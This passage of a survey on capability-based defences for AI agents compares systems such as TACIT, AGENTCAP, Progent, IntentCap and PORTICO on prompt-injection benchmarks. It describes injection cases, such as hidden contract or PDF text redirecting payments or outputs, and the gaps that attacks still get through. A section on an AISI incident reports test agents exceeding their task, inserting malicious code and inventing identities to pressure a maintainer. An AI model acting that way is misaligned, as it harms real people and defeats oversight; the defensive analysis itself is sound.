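The two systems can be compared on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office-work tools. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes, the benchmark judges the attack from the final state of the simulated environment and the record of tool calls. Odersky and colleagues moved all four domains to TACIT, ran 963 attacks on each of two models, and set the results beside CaMeL's published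 figures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither system let any attack succeed. With o4-mini-high, each let one through. The percentages of user tasks completed differed much more:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
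| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the utility of TACIT and CaMeL comparable, which is fair for banking. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL did far worse than TACIT on travel tasks. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much either system reduces utility.

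The attack that got past TACIT was mild. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

Isolation probably provided much of the protection in these tests. The tools returned e-mails, messages and web pages as classified values, so the model that chose the actions never read the injected text. The instructions to that model also include a warning that side effects inside a `map` function run immediately. This suggests that the purity rule did not cover every tool in the ported version.

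### What TACIT leaves open

Like KeyKOS, TACIT leaves covert timing channels open, so a program could leak information about a classified value through the time it takes to process it.

External commands are a larger gap. Once an agent's program starts another program, the compiler can't control what that second program does, and the only remaining protection is the operator's list of allowed commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping the list short and adding a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and connections a process can use.

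The safety of some library modules also depends on their programmers' own checks. They can mark a module as safe, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions, after checking by hand or by formal proof that nobody outside can observe what it does. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides the security they describe.

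The TACIT paper includes no tests with several agents. It predicts that TACIT will extend naturally to them, with one agent granting another a subset of its capabilities and the compiler rejecting any code that exceeds the subset.

The types also don't stop an agent from misusing what it has. If Ana's assistant holds a capability to make payments and reads an unclassified web page with an attacker's account number in it, a program that pays the attacker can pass every check. The compiler checks that the program may make payments, but it can't check whom Ana meant to pay.

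### A token for every tool call

A gateway can examine the payee because it receives the actual values in each call. It also works with agents that make ordinary tool calls instead of writing programs.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway for MCP tools that requires a fresh capability for each call. The model proposes a call and chooses an intent for it from a fixed list. A policy engine decides whether to allow the call and, if so, signs a token. The gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

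A token has thirteen fields. The right-hand column below shows their values for Ana's payment, taken from AGENTCAP's sample banking policy where it includes them.

| Field | In Ana's payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique code |
| Agent | Ana's assistant |
| Action | `write` |
| Resource | `bank_account/transfers` |
| Declared intent | `pay_bill` |
| Session | The translation job |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
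| Time of issue | The moment of approval |
| Expiry | 30 seconds later |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | `get_balance` |
| Forbidden-combination groups | `financial_write` |
| Audit reference | A pointer to the record of this decision |

The policy engine issues the token only if the request passes seven checks, in this order:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AGENTCAP puts agents that have lost its trust.
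2. The requested tool corresponds to a capability in the operator's catalogue.
3. The protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score meets the capability's threshold.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, in the same session, for every prerequisite.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

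When the agent presents the token, the gateway checks the signature and confirms that the right agent is using it for the right action and resource. It also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that it has calls left.

The declared intent only ties the token to one of the purposes that the policy's author approved. It gives no assurance that the agent is behaving well, because the model supplies the intent and an attacker may be steering the model.

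The budget counts calls, and AGENTCAP's policy language has no rule for the size of an argument. AGENTCAP can therefore limit Ana's assistant to one payment but can't directly limit that payment to 40 euros.

The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly cuts it by 30%, and each normal outcome restores 1% of the distance to 1. The agent loses write access after two anomalies in a row and goes into the sandbox after three. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. With the default settings, a single refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56 and bar it from paying anyone until it had completed about 80 normal actions. An attacker who couldn't redirect Ana's payment might therefore still be able to block it by provoking one refused call.

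### Where an argument came from

The third check addresses the payment that TACIT's types would let through. The policy's author marks certain arguments, such as a payment's recipient, as protected and sorts the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted. The user's request is trusted, while free text that the agent retrieves, such as a web page or the body of a document, is untrusted.

During the job, AGENTCAP records which values each source supplies. If Ana's request gives the translator's account number, the assistant can pay that account. If a line in the contract gives a different account number, the gateway blocks the payment because that number appears only in untrusted text. The gateway allows a value that appears in both the request and the contract.

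This works well when the user states the important values. If Ana only says "pay the translator's invoice", the correct account number is only in the invoice. The gateway will refuse the payment unless the operator has marked that field of the invoice as trusted. Once the operator does so, anyone who can alter the field can choose where the money goes. AGENTCAP's protection therefore depends on these labels, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include them in the trusted base.

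### The delegation rule

An agent that holds a token can pass some of its authority to another agent in the same session. Narrowing a grant before passing it on is called attenuation. AGENTCAP compares the new token with its parent on five points:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the call budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters are the new token's values. The new token must keep the same action and resource as the old one, and it cannot have a larger budget or a later expiry time. It must also allow fewer further delegations, so no chain can continue indefinitely.

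Suppose Ana's assistant has a token that allows three reads of the contract in the next 60 seconds and two further delegations. It can give a helper agent a token that allows one read in the next 20 seconds and one further delegation. It can't give the helper permission to write, or to read another document.

The assistant signs the new token for the helper. Sending the helper a message without a token gives it no access. The gateway verifies the chain from the helper's token back to the policy engine's original, checking that each signature is valid, that each token grants no more access than the one before it, and that nobody has revoked a link. The policy must also allow an agent of the assistant's type to delegate to one of the helper's type.

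The rule allows less than facets do in the object-capability model. Desk could turn a full reference to a file into a read-only one, but AGENTCAP's rule keeps the action and resource fixed. If the assistant's token covers a whole folder, it can't be cut down to the contract, and the operator would have to define a separate capability. The rule also compares each new token only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with a budget of three calls give three calls to each of two helpers.

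In controlled tests under one policy engine, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. Such delegation raises additional problems when the grant is a token passed along a chain of operators.

### AGENTCAP on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on a later version of AgentDojo, which has 949 attacked cases, up from 629 in the original release. They also used *InjecAgent* (2024), which combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacks are meant to cause direct harm, and 32 are meant to steal data. The table gives results for the same agent with and without AGENTCAP.

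| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded: without → with | User tasks completed under attack: without → with | Loss of task success when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

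The reductions are large, and each setting used the same policies for every model and attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and froze them before the tests. Real operators rarely know all their users' tasks in advance. Who should write such policies is a separate problem.

Each condition was run once, so the small differences in utility mean little. Without an attack, the losses were three and seven of the 97 user tasks on AgentDojo, and two and one of 51 on InjecAgent.

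The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to make the agent write something, which a gateway for tool calls doesn't govern. Others changed an argument that the policy had not protected, and the rest supplied a protected argument through a field that the policy had left unlabelled. The last two groups used gaps in the policies, and those gaps remained when GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies. Its zeros show only that it did not carry out these particular attacks in a way that got through the gaps, and another model or a better attack might.

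### Progent and its changing rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also puts a check between the agent and its tools, but the rules can change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet stated conditions. For example, a rule could allow a payment only if the amount is at most 40, which AGENTCAP's language can't express. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

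A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *P′* is the proposed replacement, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, to check whether a change only narrows the agent's permissions. If it does, Progent applies the change automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

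In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that e-mail. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the rules proposes an expansion that adds tools to read mail and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrowing that allows posts only to that name. One of the e-mails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction fools the model, adding permission to send mail would be another expansion, which someone could refuse.

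With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules more than the guarantee against unapproved expansion. The rate was 2.5% when they kept the first set of rules throughout, and 0% when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few requests to answer.

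Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on their 949 cases with GPT-4o. Progent's attack rate was about the same as AGENTCAP's, but it completed fewer user tasks. Progent completed 68.04% without attacks and 59.64% with them, while AGENTCAP completed 78.35% and 74.88%. They found that Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments the model had not foreseen. But they wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand for each domain, while a model wrote Progent's as it worked. That difference may explain the gap in task completion as much as the two designs do.

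Developers can build Progent into an agent or run it as a separate proxy. The proxy requires no change to the agent, but it can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools because those calls don't pass through it. Any gateway has the same limitation when an agent can reach a tool by another route.

### What an attack rate counts

AgentDojo's results don't always match what a gateway let through. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared the two. With a Llama model on the Slack tasks, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks as successful despite the checks, but no malicious call that changed anything had run. AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent only produces some text or attempts a call that the gateway refuses.

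AgentDojo also missed some attacks. In the banking tasks, *NOMOS* found unflagged injected payments to payees the user already knew. In nine of the office-work cases with Llama, the agent deleted things on the attacker's orders, and AgentDojo did not flag those either. The attack rates for AGENTCAP and Progent may therefore be too high in some places and too low in others.

Another difficulty is that a low rate can come from the model's caution instead of the gateway's checks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) removed the model's choice by having the test software insert the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This was possible for only 609 of the 949 cases, because the rest had no suitable tool call to insert. A test of this kind would show whether AGENTCAP's zeros with GPT-5.4 depended on the model. AgentDojo's designers described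 their attacks as relatively simple, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

### Checks closer to the resource

A gateway can inspect the name and arguments of a call, but these may not reveal everything the tool will do. For example, a project's settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to software, can make Git run other programs. An agent that supplies arbitrary Git commands may therefore be able to start a program that the gateway never checked.

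*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore puts the check in the runtime function that touches the resource. It offers the agent a fixed set of Git operations and turns off the settings that would start other programs, including external programs for comparing files. This also matters for TACIT, because Odersky and colleagues give `git diff`, which compares files, as an example of a safe command to allow.

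Before Agent libOS acts, the agent's process must be active, hold a suitable capability, stay within the limits of its task and have budget left. A policy or a person must also approve. Every condition must hold, so a person's approval doesn't make up for a missing capability. Separate checks govern where labelled data may go. An agent can start a child agent with the same authority or less. It can also write new tools for itself, but this doesn't increase its access to anything that already existed.

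Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on Agent libOS, and none of the 119 effects it carried out were unauthorised. With a plain wrapper around the same tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised, and with a wrapper that asked for confirmation, 20 of 64 were. Zhang made these wrappers deliberately simple, so the comparison shows what goes wrong without the lower-level checks but is weak evidence about commercial products. When Zhang removed the rule that child agents receive no more authority than their parents, one unauthorised effect got through.

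Agent libOS has a large trusted base, which includes the Python interpreter, the host operating system and every service the operator connects. An MCP server that Agent libOS starts on the same machine runs with the full access of the operator's account. Zhang doesn't claim to prevent prompt injection or to provide a sandbox as strong as an operating-system kernel's.

Endo, a JavaScript framework, enforces the object-capability model within the language at runtime. It freezes the objects that programs share and runs each program in a compartment. Code in a compartment can get a capability only as an argument, as a returned value, or from the variables and modules the compartment supplies. This addresses the problem of "magic names", which let Java programs reach system classes nobody had given them. Agoric and MetaMask use Endo's form of JavaScript to contain plugins and contracts written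 by others.

Endo's demonstration, the Pet Dæmon, lets people choose their own names for references and pass those references to confined plugins. It runs on the Endo daemon, which runs guest programs in separate worker processes. An agent running as a guest would start with the references its user had chosen. But Endo has no capture sets, so it couldn't certify a function as pure the way TACIT does.

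| System | Trusted base | What it blocks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Scala compiler, library, runtime, and the local model if there is one | Programs that would leak a classified value or keep a file reference after its block ends | Timing signals; the effects of allowed external commands; misuse of access the agent properly holds |
| CaMeL | Interpreter and its policies | Untrusted text that tries to change the plan; calls that use data from a forbidden source | Data that has lost its label in a model's conversation |
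| AGENTCAP | Policy engine, wrapper, gateway, keys and network transport; the operator's policy and labels | Calls that fail any of the seven checks; delegation that would widen a grant | Attacks on the agent's text; changes to unprotected arguments; values from wrongly labelled fields |
| Progent | Rule checker and solver; whoever approves expansions | Calls outside the current rules; expansions that nobody has approved | Harmful choices within the rules; attacks on the agent's text; calls to built-in tools when it runs as a proxy |
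| Agent libOS | Runtime, Python, host operating system, storage, connected services and the person who approves | Effects that lack a capability or exceed the task's limits; data sent to a recipient without clearance | Bad plans within the agent's authority; anything a connected service does on its own; data that a trusted recipient passes on |
| Endo | JavaScript engine, Endo's hardening code and daemon | Forged references; tampering with shared objects | Anything a program can do with the references it received |

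## Who decides how little authority a task needs, and for how long?

TACIT, AGENTCAP and the other systems above enforce whatever grant they receive. If operator A gives Ana's assistant access to her whole document folder, every check will pass when the assistant reads all of it. Someone still has to work out that the job needs only access to one contract, permission to create one file and a budget of 40 euros.

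Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out that least authority by definition includes enough authority to do the job, in the right amount and at the right time. A developer can often work out that amount from the code of ordinary software, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Ana's contract might refer to an annex in a separate file, and nobody would know that the translator needs the annex until the translator reached that clause. Fixed permissions that cover every task an agent supports will often be far too broad for any one of them. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that an estimate for a single task can also be too narrow or too broad.

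The authority a task needs also depends on the plan. Ana can get her translation if the assistant lets the translator read one file in the store, or if it exports her whole folder and sends that. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends comparing workable plans by the authority they use before trimming the permissions for one of them. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to make such choices itself. In a 400-task study, the training cut uses of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points. They intend the training to complement permission checks, not replace them.

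### Policies from developers and from models

A developer who writes one policy for all users knows the tools but not what each user wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

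A model can write a policy for a particular request. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six let users state permissions in ordinary language, and five predict them from the request or other context. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask to give the agent access to July's calendar, and a model turns the sentence into a formal permission. If the agent later needs more access, the system shows which permission is missing.

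Having a model set the permissions takes little effort from the user, but the model may misread the request. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can also lead to a request for broader permission than the user intended. Progent requires approval before permissions are expanded later, but a model writes the initial rules.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured the errors in a related step, in which a model read tools' descriptions and labeled each tool by what it could do, such as delete files or spend money. Yan then simulated a user banning each kind of action in turn. Relying on the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan concluded that the labels were too unreliable to be a security boundary on their own.

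### Choosing a file as a way of granting access

When Ana picks the contract in a file dialog, the computer could pass the assistant a handle to that file and give it no other access to the disk, just as the shell opened two files for `cat`. Picking the file would also grant access to it, so Ana wouldn't have to answer a separate permission prompt.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from files to cameras, contacts, location and other resources. The operating system draws buttons that apps can place on their own screens, and pressing the camera button lets the app take a picture. A button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slip it under the user's finger. In a test where apps could draw misleading copy and paste buttons and users could trust only the text beside the cursor, they fell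 for 87% of the attacks.

They also examined 100 popular Android apps, which at the time permanently kept any permission the user accepted at installation. Of 143 uses of sensitive resources, 62% followed directly from a user action and needed access only once or for one session. Only five apps needed permanent access, for example to react to incoming text messages.

Those figures come from apps that people operate by hand, and people use agents partly to avoid doing that. Ana can choose the contract and where to put the translation at the start, but she can't choose an annex that nobody has discovered yet.

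### Approval prompts

Many agents deal with unforeseen needs by asking the user. A coding agent may ask hundreds of times in a session, and users get tired of reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined this problem in 290 user reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval of the agent's actions and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

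Vendors offer ways to reduce approval prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every one in commercial use either widens what the agent may do without asking or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. Some are also hard to see or undo. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Claude's chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". They also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

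Yan tested whether rules set in advance would work better. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions a model flagged. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

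| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the assistant's requests. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked.

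The model-review group's results are more worrying for anyone who relies on prompts. The model flagged all seven excess actions, and people still approved 46% of them. Fatigue can't fully explain this, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. Some participants may have wanted the assistant to phone the airport, which Yan counted as excess because the task hadn't asked for it. The money and messages were also imaginary. Yan recruited some of the rules group separately, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable.

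### One source for each field of a grant

A prompt gives the whole decision to the user, and a model-written policy gives most of it to a model. In September 2026, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, proposed dividing the decision up. Their system, IntentCap, issues short-lived grants called leases. A lease has separate fields for details such as the tool, the destination and the expiry time, and only one kind of source may fill each field:

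- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure. These include skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job.
- Tool schemas, which describe the arguments each tool accepts, supply the form of the call and the scope of its credentials.
- The runtime environment, including documents and tool results, supplies observed values.

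In IntentCap's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as one issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead. A list of allowed tools wouldn't stop this, because the agent is allowed to create issues. IntentCap blocks the request because the repository name may not come from a PDF. The same rule blocks the request if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

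IntentCap reaches its decision in four steps:

1. A labeller marks each input according to where it arrived. A message from the user counts as the user's request, and a tool's response counts as the environment.
2. Another component reads the selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals from structured parts of the user's message. These set the most that any lease can allow.
3. A language model proposes a lease and shows where in the user's request it found values such as the repository name.
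4. A checker that contains no language model verifies every field before the action takes effect, and accepts or refuses the lease.

Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may completely control the model in step 3, which can propose anything but makes no decisions. The labeller, the component in step 2, the checker and the software that enforces the leases make up the trusted base.

On Ana's job, the rules would work roughly like this:

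| Field | Who may set it | What the checker would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| File to read | Ana, by selecting the contract | Another file that only the contract mentions |
| Destination of the translation | Ana, by choosing a place for the new file | A public folder named in a hidden line of the contract |
| Recipient of the payment | Ana, by naming the translation service's account | An account number that appears only in the invoice |
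| Fee | Ana sets a ceiling of 40 euros, and the translator may quote less | A quote of 45 euros |
| Expiry | Ana sets the latest time, and the model may propose an earlier one | A later time that the translator asks for |
| Text of the translation | The translator, working from the contract | Nothing, because this field carries only data |

The fee and expiry rows extend Zheng and colleagues' example, in which the budget counts uses instead of money. Both rows follow from the rule that a lease can only narrow what the user has allowed.

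The checker's refusal in the first row would also apply to a genuine annex mentioned in the contract, because the checker can't distinguish a genuine reference from a planted one. Ana would have to select the annex herself. She would have a similar problem if she pasted in an e-mail with the translator's account number, since the prototype doesn't let pasted documents fill any field that grants authority.

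Zheng and colleagues replayed events from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks through the checker. It accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events. In a separate test of ordinary work, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. In three tests that merged only some of the sources, it accepted between 43% and 50%.

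These results show that the separation matters for this set of events. They don't show how IntentCap would perform with a live agent under attack. Zheng and colleagues leave that to future work, along with delays and attacks on the labeller. Like AGENTCAP, IntentCap depends on correct labels.

### Access that outlasts its need

Suppose Ana selects the annex. The translator may need to open it several times, so a lease that expires after one use may be too short, but access for the rest of the job may be too long. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for temporary access that outlasts the subtask that justified it.

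Santos-Grueiro's system for coding agents, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. It works from a written contract for each task, which lists the agent's starting access, the extra access it may request, the events that end each extra grant, and anything it must never do. In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, into another, `src/serialization.py`:

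1. The agent starts with the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows that request, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing the file and offers them on the agent's next turn.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's list of options, and PORTICO rejects any attempt to reuse one.

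The agent can't extend or end a grant by saying whether it has finished. Only events from trusted sources can do that, such as a test that PORTICO launched, a change of phase in the workflow or a person's decision. The name of the second file stays in the conversation after step 5, but the name alone doesn't give the agent access to the file.

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both systems completed all ten runs of one test without going outside the task. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO always refused and the comparison system always allowed it. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the comparison system carried out every one. Six cases with a live model, covering files,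 Git and network access, had the same results.

The size of the difference isn't surprising, because a system that never withdraws access will allow its reuse. The ten runs are more useful for judging whether withdrawing access disrupts the agent's work, because closing the grants didn't stop it from finishing. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present any of these figures as estimates of how often real attackers would succeed.

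### Open internet access in 122 test runs

In July 2026, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used access they had for one purpose to do something quite different. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

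In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual network traffic, and found no evidence of resulting harm.

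No agent broke out of its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the incident an authority failure because the agents had more access than their task required. AISI's account supports this reading but includes other causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent went outside the task even though it had the instructions it needed.

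The agents needed to download tools, but open internet access also let them create accounts, submit code and contact strangers. A rule that allowed only downloads from named sites would probably have blocked the submissions and messages, but it might also have blocked a useful tool on an unlisted site. AISI had judged the wider access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not review that judgement soon enough as models improved. A grant can therefore become too wide even when nobody changes it. AISI is now adding finer network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and will require a reason for each grant of internet access.

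The conditions were unusual, so ten runs in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet.

### What tight grants cost

The usual objections to narrow grants are that they stop useful work and that each exception adds another prompt. Santos-Grueiro's main experiments, with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, tested the first objection. They used 17 scenarios that placed tempting but forbidden resources within reach, and 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through. The agent attempted each scenario and task five times under each arrangement.

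| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden action (17 scenarios) | Runs completed (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting access only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

The objection holds for a narrow grant that can't change, which left the agent unable to finish most of the tasks. Temporary grants restored most of the lost completions. The results showing zero forbidden actions depend on the contracts, because PORTICO and the scorer used the same contract, one to decide what to block and the other to decide what to count as forbidden. If a contract allowed something harmful, PORTICO wouldn't block it and the scorer wouldn't count it.

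The remaining gap of ten points came partly from grants that were too small and from requests that the agent had no way to make under the contract. Closing grants can also reduce task completion more than it did in the ten-run test. In additional runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 cases, while the system that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a grant too early, and some models didn't request a new one. AGENTCAP had a smaller drop in completion on ordinary tasks, but its policies were written for those tasks.

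PORTICO doesn't need to ask the user about each extra grant, because someone has already written a contract that specifies which requests to accept. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one set, which suggests that similar tasks can share much of the work of writing contracts, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review.

Surapani and colleagues argue that anyone testing least privilege should report wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The tests of IntentCap and PORTICO included no users, so they don't show how often someone like Ana would have to stop and select another file, or whether she would still look carefully at the tenth request.

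## How does a live reference pass between machines run by different operators?

TACIT, PORTICO and the other systems above control an agent on machines that one operator runs. In Ana's translation job, a grant also has to cross from one company to another. Operator C's document store must let operator B's translation agent read the contract because operator A's assistant asked it to. On a single computer, the kernel or language runtime would copy the reference from one program to the other. The three companies share no kernel, so their machines have to use cryptography instead.

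### Four properties of a safe reference

Miller treats a reference as a channel that carries messages from one object to another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects on three machines, and Bob holds a reference to Carol. The reference is safe if it has four properties:

- Integrity: Carol receives exactly the message Bob sent, including any references in it.
- Confidentiality: only Carol receives the message.
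- Unforgeability: Bob can't make a reference to Carol just by learning her address in memory.
- Unspoofability: another object can't arrange to receive the messages Bob sends to Carol.

References in Java have all four properties, and pointers in C++ have none. Older systems for calling objects on other machines, such as CORBA, keep references safe only when all the machines can rely on one another. Encrypting their connections protects the messages from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a participating machine from making up a reference that nobody gave it.

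### How Pluribus introduces Bob to Carol

Pluribus is the network protocol of E, a programming language that Miller helped design. E groups objects into vats, and each object belongs to exactly one vat. A vat is roughly a process that saves its state so that it can resume after a crash.

A new vat generates a private key and a matching public key, which others can use to check that the vat has the private one. The vat's identity, or VatID, is a fingerprint of the public key. No outside authority has to issue it, so Pluribus doesn't need the certificate authorities that ordinary secure web connections depend on. A VatID identifies whichever machine has the private key, so a thief who copied the key could pose as the vat.

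When vat C first lets another vat refer to Carol, it chooses a large random number to stand for her. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular belief that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use it. A reference to Carol travels between vats as three items:

`VatID of C, search path for C, Carol's Swiss number`

The search path is a list of internet addresses where vat C might be. A false address can waste time, but it can't lead Bob to an impostor, because the machine there has to prove that it holds C's private key.

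Application code normally handles none of these items. Instead, each vat creates a proxy, which is a local object that represents a remote one and forwards messages to it. Suppose vat A already has connections to vats B and C, and Alice sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol:

1. Alice calls her proxy for Bob and passes her proxy for Carol as an argument.
2. Vat A replaces the proxy for Carol with the three items and sends the message to vat B over their encrypted connection.
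3. Vat B tries the addresses in the search path. It asks each machine that answers for its public key and compares the key with the VatID.
4. The right machine proves that it holds the private key, and the two vats agree on a new secret key to encrypt their connection.
5. Vat B sends Carol's Swiss number over this connection.
6. Bob can now send messages to Carol through a proxy on vat B, without involving vat A.

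Vat B delivers Alice's message to Bob straight away, without waiting for vat C to answer. The message contains a promise in place of the proxy. A promise is a placeholder for a result that hasn't arrived yet.

Vat B has to finish step 4 before step 5. If it sent the Swiss number first, an impostor at one of the addresses could learn the number and use it to reach the real Carol.

| Property | What provides it in Pluribus | What could happen without it |
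|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The secure connection between vats | Someone on the network could change Bob's message |
| Confidentiality | The same connection | Someone on the network could read the message and any Swiss numbers in it |
| Unforgeability | The Swiss number | Any object that could connect to vat C could call Carol |
| Unspoofability | The VatID and the proof of the private key | An impostor could receive messages meant for Carol |

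These protections hold only if attackers can't guess large random numbers or break the standard algorithms. Pluribus doesn't prevent an attacker from flooding a vat with traffic or from observing which vats communicate.

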